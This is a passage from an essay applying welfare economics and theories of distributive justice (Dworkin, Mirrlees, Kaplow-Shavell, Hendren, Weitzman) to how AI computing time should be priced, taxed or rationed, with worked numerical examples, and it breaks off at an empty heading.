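Pomona College's *Dworkin Notes for September 24* contrast blindness with a taste for plovers' eggs, a rare delicacy. Blindness interferes with almost any plan, so most people would insure against it. Someone who loves plovers' eggs usually doesn't want to lose the taste, and would find it odd to call it a misfortune.

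Some cases fall in between. Suppose a model uses twice as much computing to answer in Amharic as in English. An Amharic speaker who also knows some English could switch, so her preference for Amharic looks a little like Felix's taste for films. But she did not choose the language she grew up with. According to Fleurbaey and Maniquet, Rawls and Dworkin hold people responsible for their ambitions and for how they use their resources, while the philosophers Richard Arneson and G. A. Cohen hold them responsible only for genuine choices. On Arneson and Cohen's view, she has a strong claim to extra credits. Dworkin could perhaps reach the same result by asking how many people would insure against growing up with a language that AI handles badly.

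Even people who agree on what counts as luck may find that cancelling luck conflicts with respecting choices. Fleurbaey and Maniquet give a small example, in which a person's welfare is help × effort + background. Effort and background can each be 1 or 3, all four combinations are equally common, and there are 4 units of help per person. To cancel the effect of background completely, a government could distribute the help like this:

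| | Effort 1 | Effort 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor background (1) | 5 units of help, welfare 6 | 4.33 units, welfare 14 |
| Rich background (3) | 3 units of help, welfare 6 | 3.67 units, welfare 14 |

Background no longer matters within either column. But of two people from poor backgrounds, the one who tries harder gets less help. Suppose instead that the government ignores effort and gives 5 units to everyone from a poor background and 3 to everyone from a rich one. Among the hard workers, welfare is then 16 for those from poor backgrounds and 12 for those from rich ones, so background matters again. The conflict arises because effort changes how much good the help does, and it seems likely that effort also changes how much good AI does.

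### Unequal talents

So far Ann and Ben have only traded things that already existed. Once people produce goods, there may be no allocation that is both efficient and envy-free. The economists Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler proved this in 1974 with an example that, as Thomson stresses, involves only well-behaved tastes and technology.

A simple case shows the difficulty. Ann and Ben each have ten hours a day. An hour of Ann's work produces goods worth $30, and she would need at least $20 to give up an hour of leisure. An hour of Ben's work produces goods worth $5, and he would need at least $10. Efficiency requires Ann to work all ten hours and Ben none. (The exception is an allocation where Ben works and gets no goods, and he would certainly envy Ann there.) Ann's ten hours produce $300 of goods to divide between them.

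Ann has no free time, so she envies Ben unless she gets at least $200 more than he does. Ben envies Ann if she gets over $100 more, so every division leaves at least one of them envious. If the government moves $50 or less from Ann to Ben, only Ben is envious. If it moves $100 or more, only Ann is, and for amounts in between, both are.

The two-line proof fails because Ann and Ben no longer face the same prices. An hour of leisure costs Ann $30 in lost wages and Ben $5. He can't buy her combination of work and income, because he can't sell his time at her wage.

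Varian proposed that before Ben compares himself with Ann, he should ask how long *he* would have to work to produce as much. He would need sixty hours, so by this test he has no complaint if Ann keeps all $300. Under standard conditions, efficient allocations that pass the test exist, and a market produces one if people divide the produced goods equally but each keep their own time. Pazner objected that able people then keep the whole benefit of skills they were born with.

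The alternative is to divide everything equally, including everybody's time. Ann's day is worth $300 and Ben's $50, so each gets a budget of $175. Ben spends $50 to buy back his day and has $125 left. Ann's hours cost $30 each to buy back and are worth only $20 to her, so she works all day and has $175. She would much rather have Ben's free day and $125.

Dworkin called this kind of result the slavery of the talented. In an example that Brown reports, Adrian is a superb farmer, and the other survivors bid heavily for the right to his labour and vegetables. If Adrian outbids them and then writes mediocre poetry, he has spent most of his clamshells on a right that brings him little. If he loses, they own his labour. Dworkin therefore kept talents out of the auction and dealt with them through insurance.

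*Talent, Slavery and Envy in Dworkin's Equality of Resources* (2004) argues that auctioning labour would not enslave the talented in particular, and that leaving talents out of the auction creates an inequality with no egalitarian justification. Brown describes a related reply, that Adrian's wish for leisure is an expensive taste because his leisure deprives other people of many vegetables. The reply is consistent, but it makes the price of Adrian's freedom depend on a talent he didn't choose.

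The conflict does not arise in every economy. Thomson reports the economist Thomas Piketty's result that, with a linear technology, efficient and envy-free allocations exist if less productive people always want more pay for giving up leisure than more productive people do. If Ann wanted $8 an hour instead of $20, she could receive $190 and Ben $110, and neither would envy the other. But fixed costs can create the same conflict even when everyone is equally skilled, and training an AI model is a large fixed cost.

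A reasonable working standard for AI service might be equal budgets, plus extra money for people whose disabilities make the same life cost more. This would leave some envy over talent, but defenders of the conditional reply could accept that, since every rule in the example of Ann and Ben leaves some envy or some waste.

### Equal currency for AI agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, suggest using Dworkin's auction for AI. They expect AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, to trade with each other faster than people can follow, and they worry that users with better agents will gain an advantage over others.

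The proposed auction would sell what agents need, such as computing power, access to private datasets, specialised tools and places at the front of the queue, rather than the agents themselves. Every user would start with the same amount of a virtual currency, and their agent would bid for them. This applies equal budgets to one part of the economy, much as some universities do when they allot places on courses.

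Suppose Marta and Victor each get 100 tokens a month. Marta's hearing is tomorrow, so her agent bids 70 for tonight's hour on the best model. Victor's agent bids 20 for the garden plan and saves the rest. Marta gets the hour, and Victor has more tokens left for something he cares about. Tomašev and colleagues count unspent currency in the envy test, so when Marta compares her bundle with Victor's, his includes the tokens he saved.

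The agents would need to understand their users well and have precise instructions. For example, an agent that wrongly thinks Marta's hearing is next month will save her tokens tonight instead of spending them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that high bids might need the user's approval.

Equal currency may not give people equal power in the auction. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents might bid more cleverly or get more out of the same resources, and they cite early evidence that stronger assistants negotiate better deals. Suppose Victor's agent predicts that prices will halve at three in the morning and waits, while Marta's does not. Victor then gets twice as many hours per token as Marta. The proof that equal budgets prevent envy relies on everyone being able to buy at the same prices, so Marta may envy Victor even though each started with 100 tokens. A public bidding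 program that anyone could use might narrow the gap.

Places in a queue are also hard to divide. If two people want the nine o'clock slot and the only other one is at midnight, whoever gets midnight envies the other person. Cole and Tao (2019), in *On the Existence of Pareto Efficient and Envy-Free Allocations*, observe that even with two people and two items, it can be impossible to avoid both envy and waste. They prove that a suitable lottery can avoid both before the draw, in that nobody prefers another person's chances. Tokens may help too, because whoever takes midnight can save some for another night.

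The equal allotment also has to stay equal. Tomašev and colleagues consider letting people exchange the virtual currency for ordinary money, with rules to keep these exchanges from defeating the currency's purpose. If Victor could buy as many tokens as he liked, his wealth would again give him an advantage in the auction. An equal allotment would also not by itself help Carla, who would spend many of her tokens on tasks that Omar does by hand. It is also unclear how many tokens a hospital should get if its agent acts for thousands of patients.

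Finally, the auction counts only the wishes of people who take part. Tomašev and colleagues say that people who have no agent, or do not want one to bid for them, would need some additional mechanism. A public body could bid for them, but an official would then have to guess what they want, which the auction was supposed to make unnecessary. Paying them the value of their tokens would avoid the guesswork but would require a price for the tokens in ordinary currency.

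## Can budgets be redistributed without changing how people behave?

Making real budgets more equal would mean taking a lot of money from people like Victor and giving it to people like Marta. The second welfare theorem requires these transfers to be lump-sum, meaning that Victor cannot reduce his bill by working less or giving his savings away.

### Taxing what people cannot change

Few taxes leave people's behaviour unchanged. People can avoid a tax on particular goods by buying something else. They cannot alter their estate duty after they die, but *Optimality and Comparability*, a textbook chapter on the theorem, points out that they can give their money away while they are alive.

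A flat charge on every adult comes closest to a tax that doesn't change how people behave. Britain tried one, the Poll Tax, in the late 1980s to pay for local government. By unofficial estimates, perhaps as many as a million people avoided it by moving house and staying off the official registers. Keeping track of everybody's address was also very expensive. Even a flat charge that worked would not redistribute anything by itself, because it would take the same amount from Victor as from Marta.

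To narrow the gap, the government has to tax Victor more based on a fact about him that he cannot change. Eye colour is one such fact, but it has nothing to do with what he can afford. Only Victor knows the relevant facts, such as his earning ability and his tastes. His market choices partly reveal them, but he can choose differently once he notices that his tax depends on those choices.

The textbook chapter illustrates this with IQ tests. Suppose IQ alone determined what people could earn. A government that wanted to redistribute would have to tax high scores, and clever people would then do badly on purpose. If it taxed low scores instead, it could trust the results, because everyone would try to do well, but it would not be redistributing to those who could earn least. Economists would say that the tax on high scores is not incentive compatible, because people do not do best by revealing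 the truth about themselves. Hammond makes the same point about skills in general. Governments cannot observe what workers could earn, so they tax what workers actually earn.

### An example with two workers

The Scottish economist James Mirrlees built the modern theory of income taxation on this problem in 1971. To see how it arises, suppose Nora and Joe each have one unit of time. Working all of it, Nora would produce 2 units of goods and Joe would produce 1. Each has the utility ln(consumption) + ln(leisure), where leisure is the time they do not work. Without taxes or transfers, each works half the time, so Nora consumes 1 and Joe 0.5.

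Suppose the government knows who is who and wants the largest possible sum of utilities.

1. A little more consumption adds 1/consumption to a person's utility. The sum is largest when this is the same for both, so both consume the same amount, c.
2. A little more leisure adds 1/leisure. Leisure costs society 2 units of goods per unit of Nora's time but only 1 per unit of Joe's, so she should have half as much of it. The right amounts are c/2 for Nora and c for Joe.
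3. Together they consume 2c and produce 2 × (1 − c/2) + (1 − c), which is 3 − 2c. These must be equal, so c is 0.75.

Nora therefore works 0.625 of her time and produces 1.25, while Joe works 0.25 of his and produces 0.25. The government takes 0.5 from Nora and gives it to Joe. If the transfer is lump-sum, both will choose these hours themselves.

Nora ends up worse off than Joe, with the same consumption and half the leisure. The plan makes her work longer because her time produces more.

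Now suppose the government can observe only earnings. Nora can earn 0.25, just as Joe does, in an eighth of her time. The government then mistakes her for a less able worker and pays her the grant of 0.5. She still consumes 0.75, but her leisure rises from 0.375 to 0.875. Two people now claim the grant and nobody pays the tax, so the government can't fund the grants.

Measuring hours as well as earnings would help if the measurements were reliable. The textbook *Public Finance* notes that income and hours together would reveal a person's wage, which indicates her ability. But Nora could claim to work slowly for very long hours, and an inspector would have trouble proving otherwise.

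The plan would fail even if it asked less of Nora. A tax of about 0.24 would leave her and Joe equally well off, but she would still gain by posing as less able, because she can earn Joe's income in half the time. As long as Joe works at all, she will pose unless honesty leaves her better off than he is. So if talent is hidden, no government can fully cancel the advantage it brings, whichever theory of fairness recommends doing so. Equal shares of land or computing avoid this problem because nobody's share depends on talent.

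### How much redistribution is still possible

A government that observes only earnings can still redistribute, but only to the point where Nora is just willing to be honest about how much she could earn. The table compares four policies. The last column gives each policy's gain in total utility as a share of the gain that a government with full information could achieve.

| | Nora works | Nora consumes | Joe works | Joe consumes | Share of possible gain |
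|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No redistribution | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% |
| Lump-sum transfer, abilities known | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 100% |
| Best possible tax on earnings | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.36 | 0.52 | about 50% |
| Flat 17% tax, equal grant to both | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.47 | about 10% |

The best tax on earnings moves only about 0.16 from Nora to Joe, compared with 0.5 under the lump-sum plan. It also takes 19 per cent of the last bit that Joe earns, even though it is supposed to help him, because this makes it less attractive for Nora to pose as him. When Joe works a little less, he gives up some income and gains free time. Nora could earn that income in half the time, so if she copied him she would lose the same income but gain only half as much free time.

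This tax performs well partly because there are only two kinds of worker. A flat tax that pays everyone an equal grant is much simpler to run, but even at its best rate it achieves only about a tenth of the possible gain. It also lowers total output by 9 per cent, because both kinds of worker keep less of what they earn and both receive a grant.

Hammond would hesitate to call such taxes inefficient. He suggests that an arrangement is inefficient only if some workable alternative could make people better off after covering its own costs. A lump-sum transfer based on Nora's ability isn't workable, so it is a poor standard for judging the other rows. But its unworkability also weakens the reply's claim that governments can deal with budgets first and leave markets to produce an efficient outcome, because once taxes depend on earnings, redistribution affects how much people work and therefore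 how much there is to distribute.

### The "revolutionary's handbook"

A government with perfect information might still lack the power to act on it. The economist Amartya Sen wrote that the second welfare theorem belongs in a "revolutionary's handbook", because reaching a just outcome through the market could require a complete change in who owns what. Yet the people who invoke the theorem are often conservatives defending the market as it is. *Could homo œconomicus become a revolutionary?* (Arnsperger and De Villé, 2002) quotes the two passages, from 1987 and 1993, in which Sen made this argument.

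Sen had two reasons for doubting that governments could carry out the transfers. His main concern in these passages is political power, since a government may know exactly what to take from Victor and still be unable to pass the law. He mentions missing information only in passing, when he says that politics would matter "even if the necessary lump-sum transfers were identifiable".

He adds that when a government cannot rearrange ownership freely, the second theorem guarantees nothing about the actual economy. The first theorem still applies, so a defender of the policy reply who expects no redistribution can say that it is efficient for Victor to get the hour, but that is consistent with the plutocracy objection.

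Arnsperger and De Villé think the political obstacle is worse than Sen suggests. In their example, one person owns 5.5 units of one good and 3.5 of another, while the other person owns half a unit of each. Equal ownership would give each of them 3 units of the first good and 2 of the second. If the change needs everyone's consent, the rich person will refuse it unless he cares about justice.

Arnsperger and De Villé connect this with an older result about large economies. An outcome is stable if no group could do better by leaving and trading among themselves with what they own. In a very large economy, the only stable outcomes are the competitive equilibria that start from existing ownership. So if a redistribution must give no person or group a reason to leave, it can lead only to outcomes that the market could have reached without it. They conclude that the self-interested traders of the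 standard model would never bring about the redistribution that the theorem requires. Real voters have approved a good deal of redistribution, some of it at their own expense, so this may be more of a problem for the model than for politics. It does show that fair budgets depend on motives that the theorem leaves out.

### What redistribution costs in practice

The American economist Arthur Okun compared redistribution to carrying money from the rich to the poor in a leaky bucket. Some of the money is spent on administration, and some is never earned because people work or save less. In *Equality and Efficiency* (1975), he asked readers how much leakage they would accept before opposing the transfer. He would himself accept up to 60 per cent for a tax on the richest twentieth of families to help the poorest fifth.

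The flat tax in the table has a leak of this kind. It harms Nora as much as losing 0.051 units of goods would and helps Joe as much as receiving 0.038 units would, so about a quarter of what she loses never reaches him. Whether that is too much depends on the welfare weights. In the auction for the hour of AI, a dollar did Marta twenty times as much good as it did Victor. With those weights, a transfer from Victor to Marta that lost 90 per cent of the money along the way would still do her twice as much good as it did him harm.

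Some recent evidence comes from a trial run by OpenResearch, a research non-profit. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, helped to fund it after suggesting that automation might one day call for a universal basic income. The trial enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois, with household incomes averaging about $29,900. A random 1,000 received $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions attached, and the other 2,000 received $50 a month. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for work and earnings.

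Excluding the payments, recipients' incomes were about $1,800 a year, or roughly 5 per cent, lower than the control group's. Recipients worked one to two hours a week less, and their partners cut their hours by about as much. The share of recipients in the labour market fell by 3.9 percentage points. The first version of the paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The employment effects of a guaranteed income* (2024), put this fall at 2.0 points, so the estimate has not been very stable. For each dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 29 cents.

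Recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure. Vivalt and colleagues asked detailed questions about working conditions, because the money might have let people hold out for better jobs, but they found no improvement. Recipients became more interested in starting businesses but did not clearly start more of them.

Of the 29-cent fall in earnings per dollar granted, only the lost tax revenue is a leak in Okun's sense. A grant that does not shrink as earnings rise leaves the reward for an extra hour of work unchanged, but people may still work less because they are richer and want more free time. Economists call this an income effect. Under the ideal lump-sum plan, Joe's earnings fell from 0.5 to 0.25 after a grant of 0.5, or 50 cents per dollar, and nothing was wasted.

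A lump-sum tax would have the opposite effect on the people who paid it. Nora worked more under the ideal plan, and her extra output exactly replaced what Joe no longer produced. Vivalt and colleagues doubt that the two effects would cancel out, because the poorer people in their sample cut their earnings less than the better-off ones did. If the same pattern held further up the income scale, a lump-sum tax on the rich would raise their earnings by more than the grants lowered poor people's earnings. The comparison is exploratory, though, and everyone in it had a fairly low income.

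### What an untaxed grant cannot show

Non-profit organisations gave the trial's payments as gifts, which did not count as taxable income. Nobody in the trial paid a tax to fund them. A government that paid such grants to everyone would have to raise the money, and its taxes would change the reward for work.

Suppose a country pays every adult $12,000 a year, and average earnings are $60,000 per adult. A flat tax on earnings would have to be 20 per cent to fund this, even if everyone worked as much as before. A woman on average earnings pays $12,000 and gets $12,000 back, so she could buy what she bought before. But each extra hour now earns her 20 per cent less, which gives her a reason to work less even though she is no richer. If people work less and total earnings fall by 5 per cent, the rate has to rise to about 21 per cent. The OpenResearch trial did not measure how such a tax would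 affect work or the rate needed.

The trial was also temporary. Recipients knew when the payments would end, and towards the end they did more to look for work. Someone who expected $1,000 a month for life might leave a job for good, or train for a career that takes ten years to pay off. A national scheme could also change wages and prices. An employer will hardly notice if one warehouse worker in a thousand cuts her hours, but it may have to raise wages if all its workers do.

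Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, reviewed 30 randomised American pilots that reported effects on employment. On average, the share of people in work rose by 0.8 percentage points. But half of these pilots paid 151 people or fewer, and many lost touch with a large share of participants. In the four pilots with at least 500 recipients, employment fell by an average of 3.2 points. The larger pilots deserve more weight, although they too took place during or soon after the pandemic.

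Evidence from outside the pilots varies widely. Corinth and Mayhew cite one study in which American lottery winners earned 52 cents less for each extra dollar of unearned income, and another that found almost no effect from Alaska's yearly dividend to residents. None of these findings shows how taxes would affect the work of the people who pay them.

The policy reply therefore cannot treat redistribution as free, but nor do the trials suggest that grants make people stop working. (Whether the cost of taxes justifies changing AI prices instead is a further question.)

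### Would AI make redistribution easier?

Nora can pose as Joe because her budget comes from work and the tax office can't observe her ability. If AI systems did most of the work, budgets would depend mainly on who owned the data centres, land and company shares. A tax office can observe ownership more easily than ability.

Some of the income from them would be rent, meaning income beyond what it takes to keep something in its present use. Suppose a site beside a hydroelectric dam earns its owner $10 million a year as the location of a data centre and would earn $1 million in any other use. After a tax of $8 million, the owner still has $2 million and keeps the data centre. A tax on pure rent is about as close to a lump-sum tax as a government can get.

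Capital that someone has to build first is harder to tax without changing behaviour. A surprise levy on finished data centres comes too late to affect whether they were built, but investors who expect another levy will build fewer. This matters if fair budgets need repeated transfers, since people learn to expect them.

Taxing AI profits may also raise the problem of hidden information. Imagine that an AI company earns $5 billion from a model and says it would not have risked training it for less. If this is true, a tax on those profits discourages the company from training the next model. If it would have accepted $2 billion, the other $3 billion is rent. The company has a reason to overstate the minimum it would have accepted, just as Nora had a reason to understate her ability.

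In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2025), Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood expect that AI could erode people's consumption and their income from work, the two main things governments now tax. In the first of the two stages they analyse, machines replace human labour, and they find that taxes on consumption could become the main source of revenue. Such taxes normally discourage work by reducing what a wage will buy, but this matters little once few people earn wages. Consumption taxes also reach existing fortunes when the owners spend them, and a constant rate does not penalise saving.

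In the second stage, autonomous AI systems produce most of the economy's output and also use up a growing share of it, for example by building more computing capacity. Human consumption is then too small a share of output for a tax on it to raise enough revenue, so the government has to tax the AI systems themselves. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting. If a fish stock grows by 10 per cent a year and a fleet takes 4 per cent, the stock still grows by 6 per cent, but it stops growing if the fleet takes the full 10. A higher tax on AI systems similarly pays for more human consumption now but leaves a smaller economy to tax later. The best rate depends on how much people care about the future.

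In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue that once machines can fully replace workers, wealth will pile up with those who already own capital, and that only a steeply progressive tax on capital could prevent extreme inequality. Countries would have to coordinate the tax, because owners can move their capital to wherever taxes are low.

These arguments concern economies where AI can do almost all paid work. As long as most people live mainly on wages, much of the difference between their budgets will come from earning ability, and governments will still face Mirrlees's problem. A shift of income towards capital would leave more of the tax base with people who can afford to fight a tax, so it could ease the shortage of information but make redistribution politically harder.

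## If redistribution is costly or never comes, should AI still be priced by the market?

To help poorer people, a government could make companies charge Victor more than Marta for the same hour of AI, but a price that rises with income discourages work just as a tax on earnings does. It also leads people to use the wrong amounts of AI. This gives defenders of the policy reply a good argument against using AI prices to redistribute, even without lump-sum transfers.

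### Two distortions instead of one

*Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) makes this argument about legal rules, such as damages that depend on how rich the defendant is. It carries over easily to AI. Suppose a worker pays 40 per cent income tax, and her AI costs her 5 cents more for each extra dollar she earns. If she earns another $100, she pays $40 in tax and $5 more for AI, and keeps $55. With a 45 per cent tax and one AI price for everybody, she would also keep $55. Her incentive to work is the same in both cases, but only the income-linked price changes how much AI people buy.

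To see what this costs, suppose Hanna earns $1,080 a month more than Luis, and they like AI equally. A little more AI is worth $20 an hour to each of them when they have none, and this value falls steadily to $10 an hour when they have ten hours. An hour costs the company $10 to supply.

1. If everyone pays $10, Hanna and Luis each buy 10 hours.
2. If Hanna pays $14 and Luis $8, she buys 6 hours and he buys 12. The company still covers its costs. Hanna is $32 worse off than at a price of $10, and Luis is $22 better off.
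3. If everyone pays $10, and the government takes $32 more from Hanna in tax and pays Luis $22, both are exactly as well off as in step 2. The government has $10 left.

The income-linked prices wasted the $10. They led Hanna to give up four hours that were worth an average of $12 each to her and would have cost $10 each to supply. They also led Luis to buy two extra hours that cost $10 each to supply but were worth only about $9 each to him.

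The tax does not give anyone a new reason to earn less. Someone who moves up from Luis's income to Hanna's loses $54 under either plan, or 5 cents of each extra dollar. The government can therefore share out the remaining $10 and make both of them better off than under income-linked prices.

People might not notice that their AI bills rise with their pay, in which case the income-linked price would discourage work less than a tax. Kaplow and Shavell considered this possibility for legal rules but saw no reason to expect people to underestimate such effects rather than overestimate them.

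They also ranked the ways of taking money from the rich. An income tax is usually best, followed by a tax on things that rich people buy, such as yachts. A rule that makes yacht owners take excessive care comes last, because it discourages yachting as much as a tax would and also wastes the effort spent on the extra care. By the same reasoning, a surcharge on Victor's AI is better than a rule that makes him wait while chips stand idle, because the surcharge at least raises money for Marta.

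### What the argument assumes

The argument is closely related to a theorem the economists Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz proved in 1976. Suppose people differ only in how much they can earn, and the hours they work do not affect how they would divide a given sum among goods. Then, if the government chooses its income tax well, taxes and subsidies on particular goods cannot improve on the result.

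If Nora poses as a less able worker by earning only Joe's income, she has Joe's budget. Since she also has his tastes, she buys as much AI as he does, so no one can tell from her purchases that she is more able. Changing the price of AI therefore does nothing to stop her from posing as Joe.

The assumption about working hours is doubtful for some AI services. Kaplow and Shavell note that an income tax discourages work less if the government also taxes goods that people enjoy in their free time and subsidises goods that replace free time. An AI that makes films to order gives people a reason to work less, while one that watches over an elderly parent may free them to work more. This could justify taxing the films and subsidising the care, regardless of whether rich or poor people use them more.

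The assumption that everyone has the same tastes is more doubtful still. Doligalski, Dworczak and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design*, prove a version of the theorem that allows tastes to differ. Governments should still leave the prices of goods alone if tastes meet three conditions:

- Among people with the same earning ability, tastes do not affect how much good another dollar does.
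- Tastes do not affect welfare weights.
- Tastes are statistically unrelated to earning ability.

If any of these conditions fails, the theorem's conclusion fails too.

The last condition matters most for AI. Suppose Ines and Tom each earn $25,000 a year. Ines is a programmer who works two days a week and spends $200 a month on AI for her hobbies. Tom cleans offices full time and spends $20. If this pattern is common, a tax on AI falls mainly on people who could earn more than they do, whereas an income tax treats them the same as anyone else with their income. Emmanuel Saez showed in 2002 that a government can gain by taxing a good that people with higher earning ability like more than others on the same income do.

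A tax would not necessarily help Marta, because it would make her AI more expensive. And if people who write badly or cannot afford training rely on AI to make up for it, the same reasoning supports a subsidy. Choosing between a tax and a subsidy would take evidence on how much people with the same income but different abilities spend on AI.

### Need that the tax office cannot see

Tastes also include needs. Marta and another woman with the same income pay the same tax, but only Marta has a hearing tomorrow. Once she has paid for the AI, she has less left for food and rent, so another dollar does her more good than it does the other woman. This difference shows in what they buy but not in what they earn, so no income tax can account for it.

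In this situation, Doligalski and colleagues find that a government should subsidise small purchases and tax large ones. A small subsidy wastes little. If Luis's price falls from $10 to $9.90, he gains about $1 and only half a cent is wasted, so the subsidy is worthwhile even if a dollar does him just 1 per cent more good than it does the people who pay for it. Larger subsidies are harder to justify because the waste grows with the square of the price cut, so a cut of $2 wastes $2.

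For AI, such a policy might give everyone a few cheap hours and charge heavy users more than cost. Doligalski and colleagues find that a government that cared only about the least able would charge heavy users as much as a profit-seeking monopolist would. Their model has only two levels of ability, and people at the lower level cannot earn anything, so it can show that such a policy may help, but not how generous the cheap hours should be.

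They find less support for discounts that depend on income. Once the income tax takes as much from able people as it can without leading them to earn less and pass as less able, a discount for low earners gives them another reason to do so. In the model, such discounts make sense only if the government's wish to redistribute from able to less able people is fairly weak. The government then taxes the able more lightly than it could, so it can offer low earners a discount without leading the able to earn less to get it.

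### If the compensation never arrives

The double-distortion argument compares an income-linked price with a higher tax. A legislature persuaded by it might abolish the income-linked price and never raise the tax. Hanna then gains $32 and Luis loses $22. The total rises by $10, which many economists would count as a gain in efficiency. But if a dollar does Luis twice as much good as it does Hanna, his loss counts as $44 against her $32, and the reform has done more harm than good. Hanna could compensate Luis out of her gain, but that helps him only if she does. Weitzman (1977) remarked in *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity* that the compensation which would justify market prices is "practically never paid".

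Kaplow and Shavell doubted that courts could redistribute much without legislators noticing, and legislators could presumably then take the money back through taxes. The legal scholars Lee Anne Fennell and Richard McAdams replied that Kaplow and Shavell were treating every form of redistribution as equally hard to get through a legislature. Voters who would refuse Luis a cheque may be willing to give him cheaper AI. Zachary Liscow and Abigail Pershing surveyed Americans and found much stronger support for redistribution in kind than for cash transfers (cited in Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers, 2023, *Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms*).

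Liscow has also argued that policies based on willingness to pay tend to favour the rich. If a public data centre always expands where bids are highest, it will keep expanding for people like Victor. Legislatures do not usually adjust taxes after each such decision, so the losses to people like Marta can add up.

Income-linked prices remain inefficient despite these replies, but the replies matter because the realistic alternative may be a 40 per cent tax and no help for Luis, rather than a 45 per cent tax that pays for his $22. Even so, a single company would have trouble charging by income, because a rival could offer AI to Hanna for $10, leaving nobody to pay for Luis's discount.

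### What compensation would cost

Around 1940, the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed asking whether winners could compensate losers. People who apply this test usually just add up everyone's willingness to pay, which treats compensation as free.

Hendren (2020) corrects for this in *Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights*. His weight for each income level is what it costs the government to make people at that level one dollar better off, after allowing for changes in how much everyone earns. Using American tax returns from 2012 and earlier estimates of how people respond to taxes, he estimates a weight of about 1.15 for the lowest incomes and 0.65 for the highest. The weight falls to 1 at an income of around $43,000 a year.

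Giving low earners an extra $1 through a tax credit costs the government more than $1, because some people change their earnings to qualify for a larger credit. Cutting top earners' taxes by $1 costs it less than $1, because they respond by earning more and pay tax on the extra income. So giving up $1 of benefits to the poor could pay for about $1.77 of benefits to the rich, while taking $1 from the rich provides only about 57 cents for the poor.

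Suppose a public computing centre has one hour to give away. Victor would pay $400 for it and Marta $40. Victor has a top income and Marta one of the lowest, so Hendren's weights turn the bids into:

- Victor: $400 × 0.65 = $260
- Marta: $40 × 1.15 = $46

Victor still wins the hour easily. The government could give it to him and raise his taxes until he was no better off than without it. That would bring in about $260, enough to make Marta $226 better off. She would much prefer that to the hour, for which she would pay only $40.

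If Victor would pay only $60, his weighted bid would be $39, and Marta should get the hour instead. In general, she should get it if her bid is more than 57 per cent of his.

If no tax follows, Hendren's weights are the wrong ones to use. A dollar does Marta twenty times as much good as it does Victor, so she would need to bid only $20 against his $400 to deserve the hour. Under Hendren's weights, she would need to bid $226. For any bid between $20 and $226, the hour should go to Victor if the government will tax him and pay her, and to Marta if it won't.

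Hendren's weights are also the welfare weights that would make the existing American tax schedule the best one possible, but they may not reflect the country's moral values. In *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy*, Lockwood and Weinzierl inferred weights from American taxes between 1979 and 2010 and concluded that reading moral values from such weights is less straightforward than economists might hope. A low tax on Victor may reflect his political influence rather than a public belief that his dollars matter nearly as much as Marta's.

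The calculation also assumes that the government can pay Marta in particular, but the tax office sees only her income. Suppose ten people earn what she does, and she is the only one with a hearing. To be sure of compensating Marta for the lost hour, the government would have to pay all ten $40. At $1.15 per dollar, this would cost $460, more than the $260 it could raise from Victor. It also couldn't tax Victor without taxing others on his income who did not get an hour. Hendren acknowledges the problem and proposes stricter tests for when people on the same income want different things. Sometimes neither policy passes these tests.

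His figures may not apply in other countries. He cites an estimate for France that puts the weight on the richest people close to zero, because taxing them more would raise almost no extra revenue. With that weight, even Victor's $400 would count for almost nothing, and Marta should get the hour.

### When an equal ration works better than a price

If the government cannot compensate the people who lose out, it might give everyone the same amount of AI instead. Weitzman worked out when equal shares would get a good to the people who need it most.

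In his model, each person's purchases depend on their need and on λ, the good that another dollar does them. He scales λ so that it averages 1. The ideal allocation gives each person the average amount plus an adjustment for need, ε. The market gives them:

average amount + ε − B × p × (λ − 1)

Here p is the price and B measures how strongly purchases respond to it. A poor person has a λ above 1, so she gets less than the ideal amount, while a rich person gets more. Under an equal ration, wealth doesn't affect how much a person gets, but neither does need.

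Suppose there are 10 hours of AI per person, and need raises or lowers the ideal amount by 4 hours. The table compares equal rations with two markets, one where income shifts purchases by 6 hours and another where incomes are closer together and the shift is 2 hours.

| | Ideal hours | Equal ration | Market, unequal incomes | Market, more equal incomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High need, poor | 14 | 10 | 8 | 12 |
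| High need, rich | 14 | 10 | 20 | 16 |
| Low need, poor | 6 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Low need, rich | 6 | 10 | 12 | 8 |
| Average squared error | 0 | 16 | 36 | 4 |

Rationing does better than the market when incomes are unequal, because the market then gives more hours to rich people with little need than to poor people with great need. The market does better when incomes are closer together. Weitzman's general rule is that the market does better if the variance of ε is larger than B²p² times the variance of λ, which means that needs must vary more than the effect of income on what people buy. A higher price strengthens that effect, so the case for rationing is stronger for scarce hours on the best model than for cheap everyday use.

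An AI company could in principle test this on its own sales. According to Weitzman's formula, the price does better if variation among people on the same income makes up more than half of the total variation in purchases. In the table, the variance among people on the same income is 16. That is about 31% of the total variance of 52 when incomes are unequal, and 80% of the total of 20 when they are more equal, so the test gives the right answer in both cases.

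One weakness of the test is that it measures need by what people buy. If Victor orders more garden plans than other rich people do, the formula counts this as greater need. Weitzman also assumes that need is unrelated to income. He leaves out what happens to the money the market raises, which he warns might be the most important consideration of all. If the proceeds went to poor people, they might prefer the money to the ration.

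Weitzman admits departing from the usual economic view that people are the best judges of what they want. He has in mind goods, such as legal aid, that society wants people to have according to need, whatever else they own. Help with an eviction hearing would fit that description well, but garden plans would not.

### When willingness to pay is still a good guide

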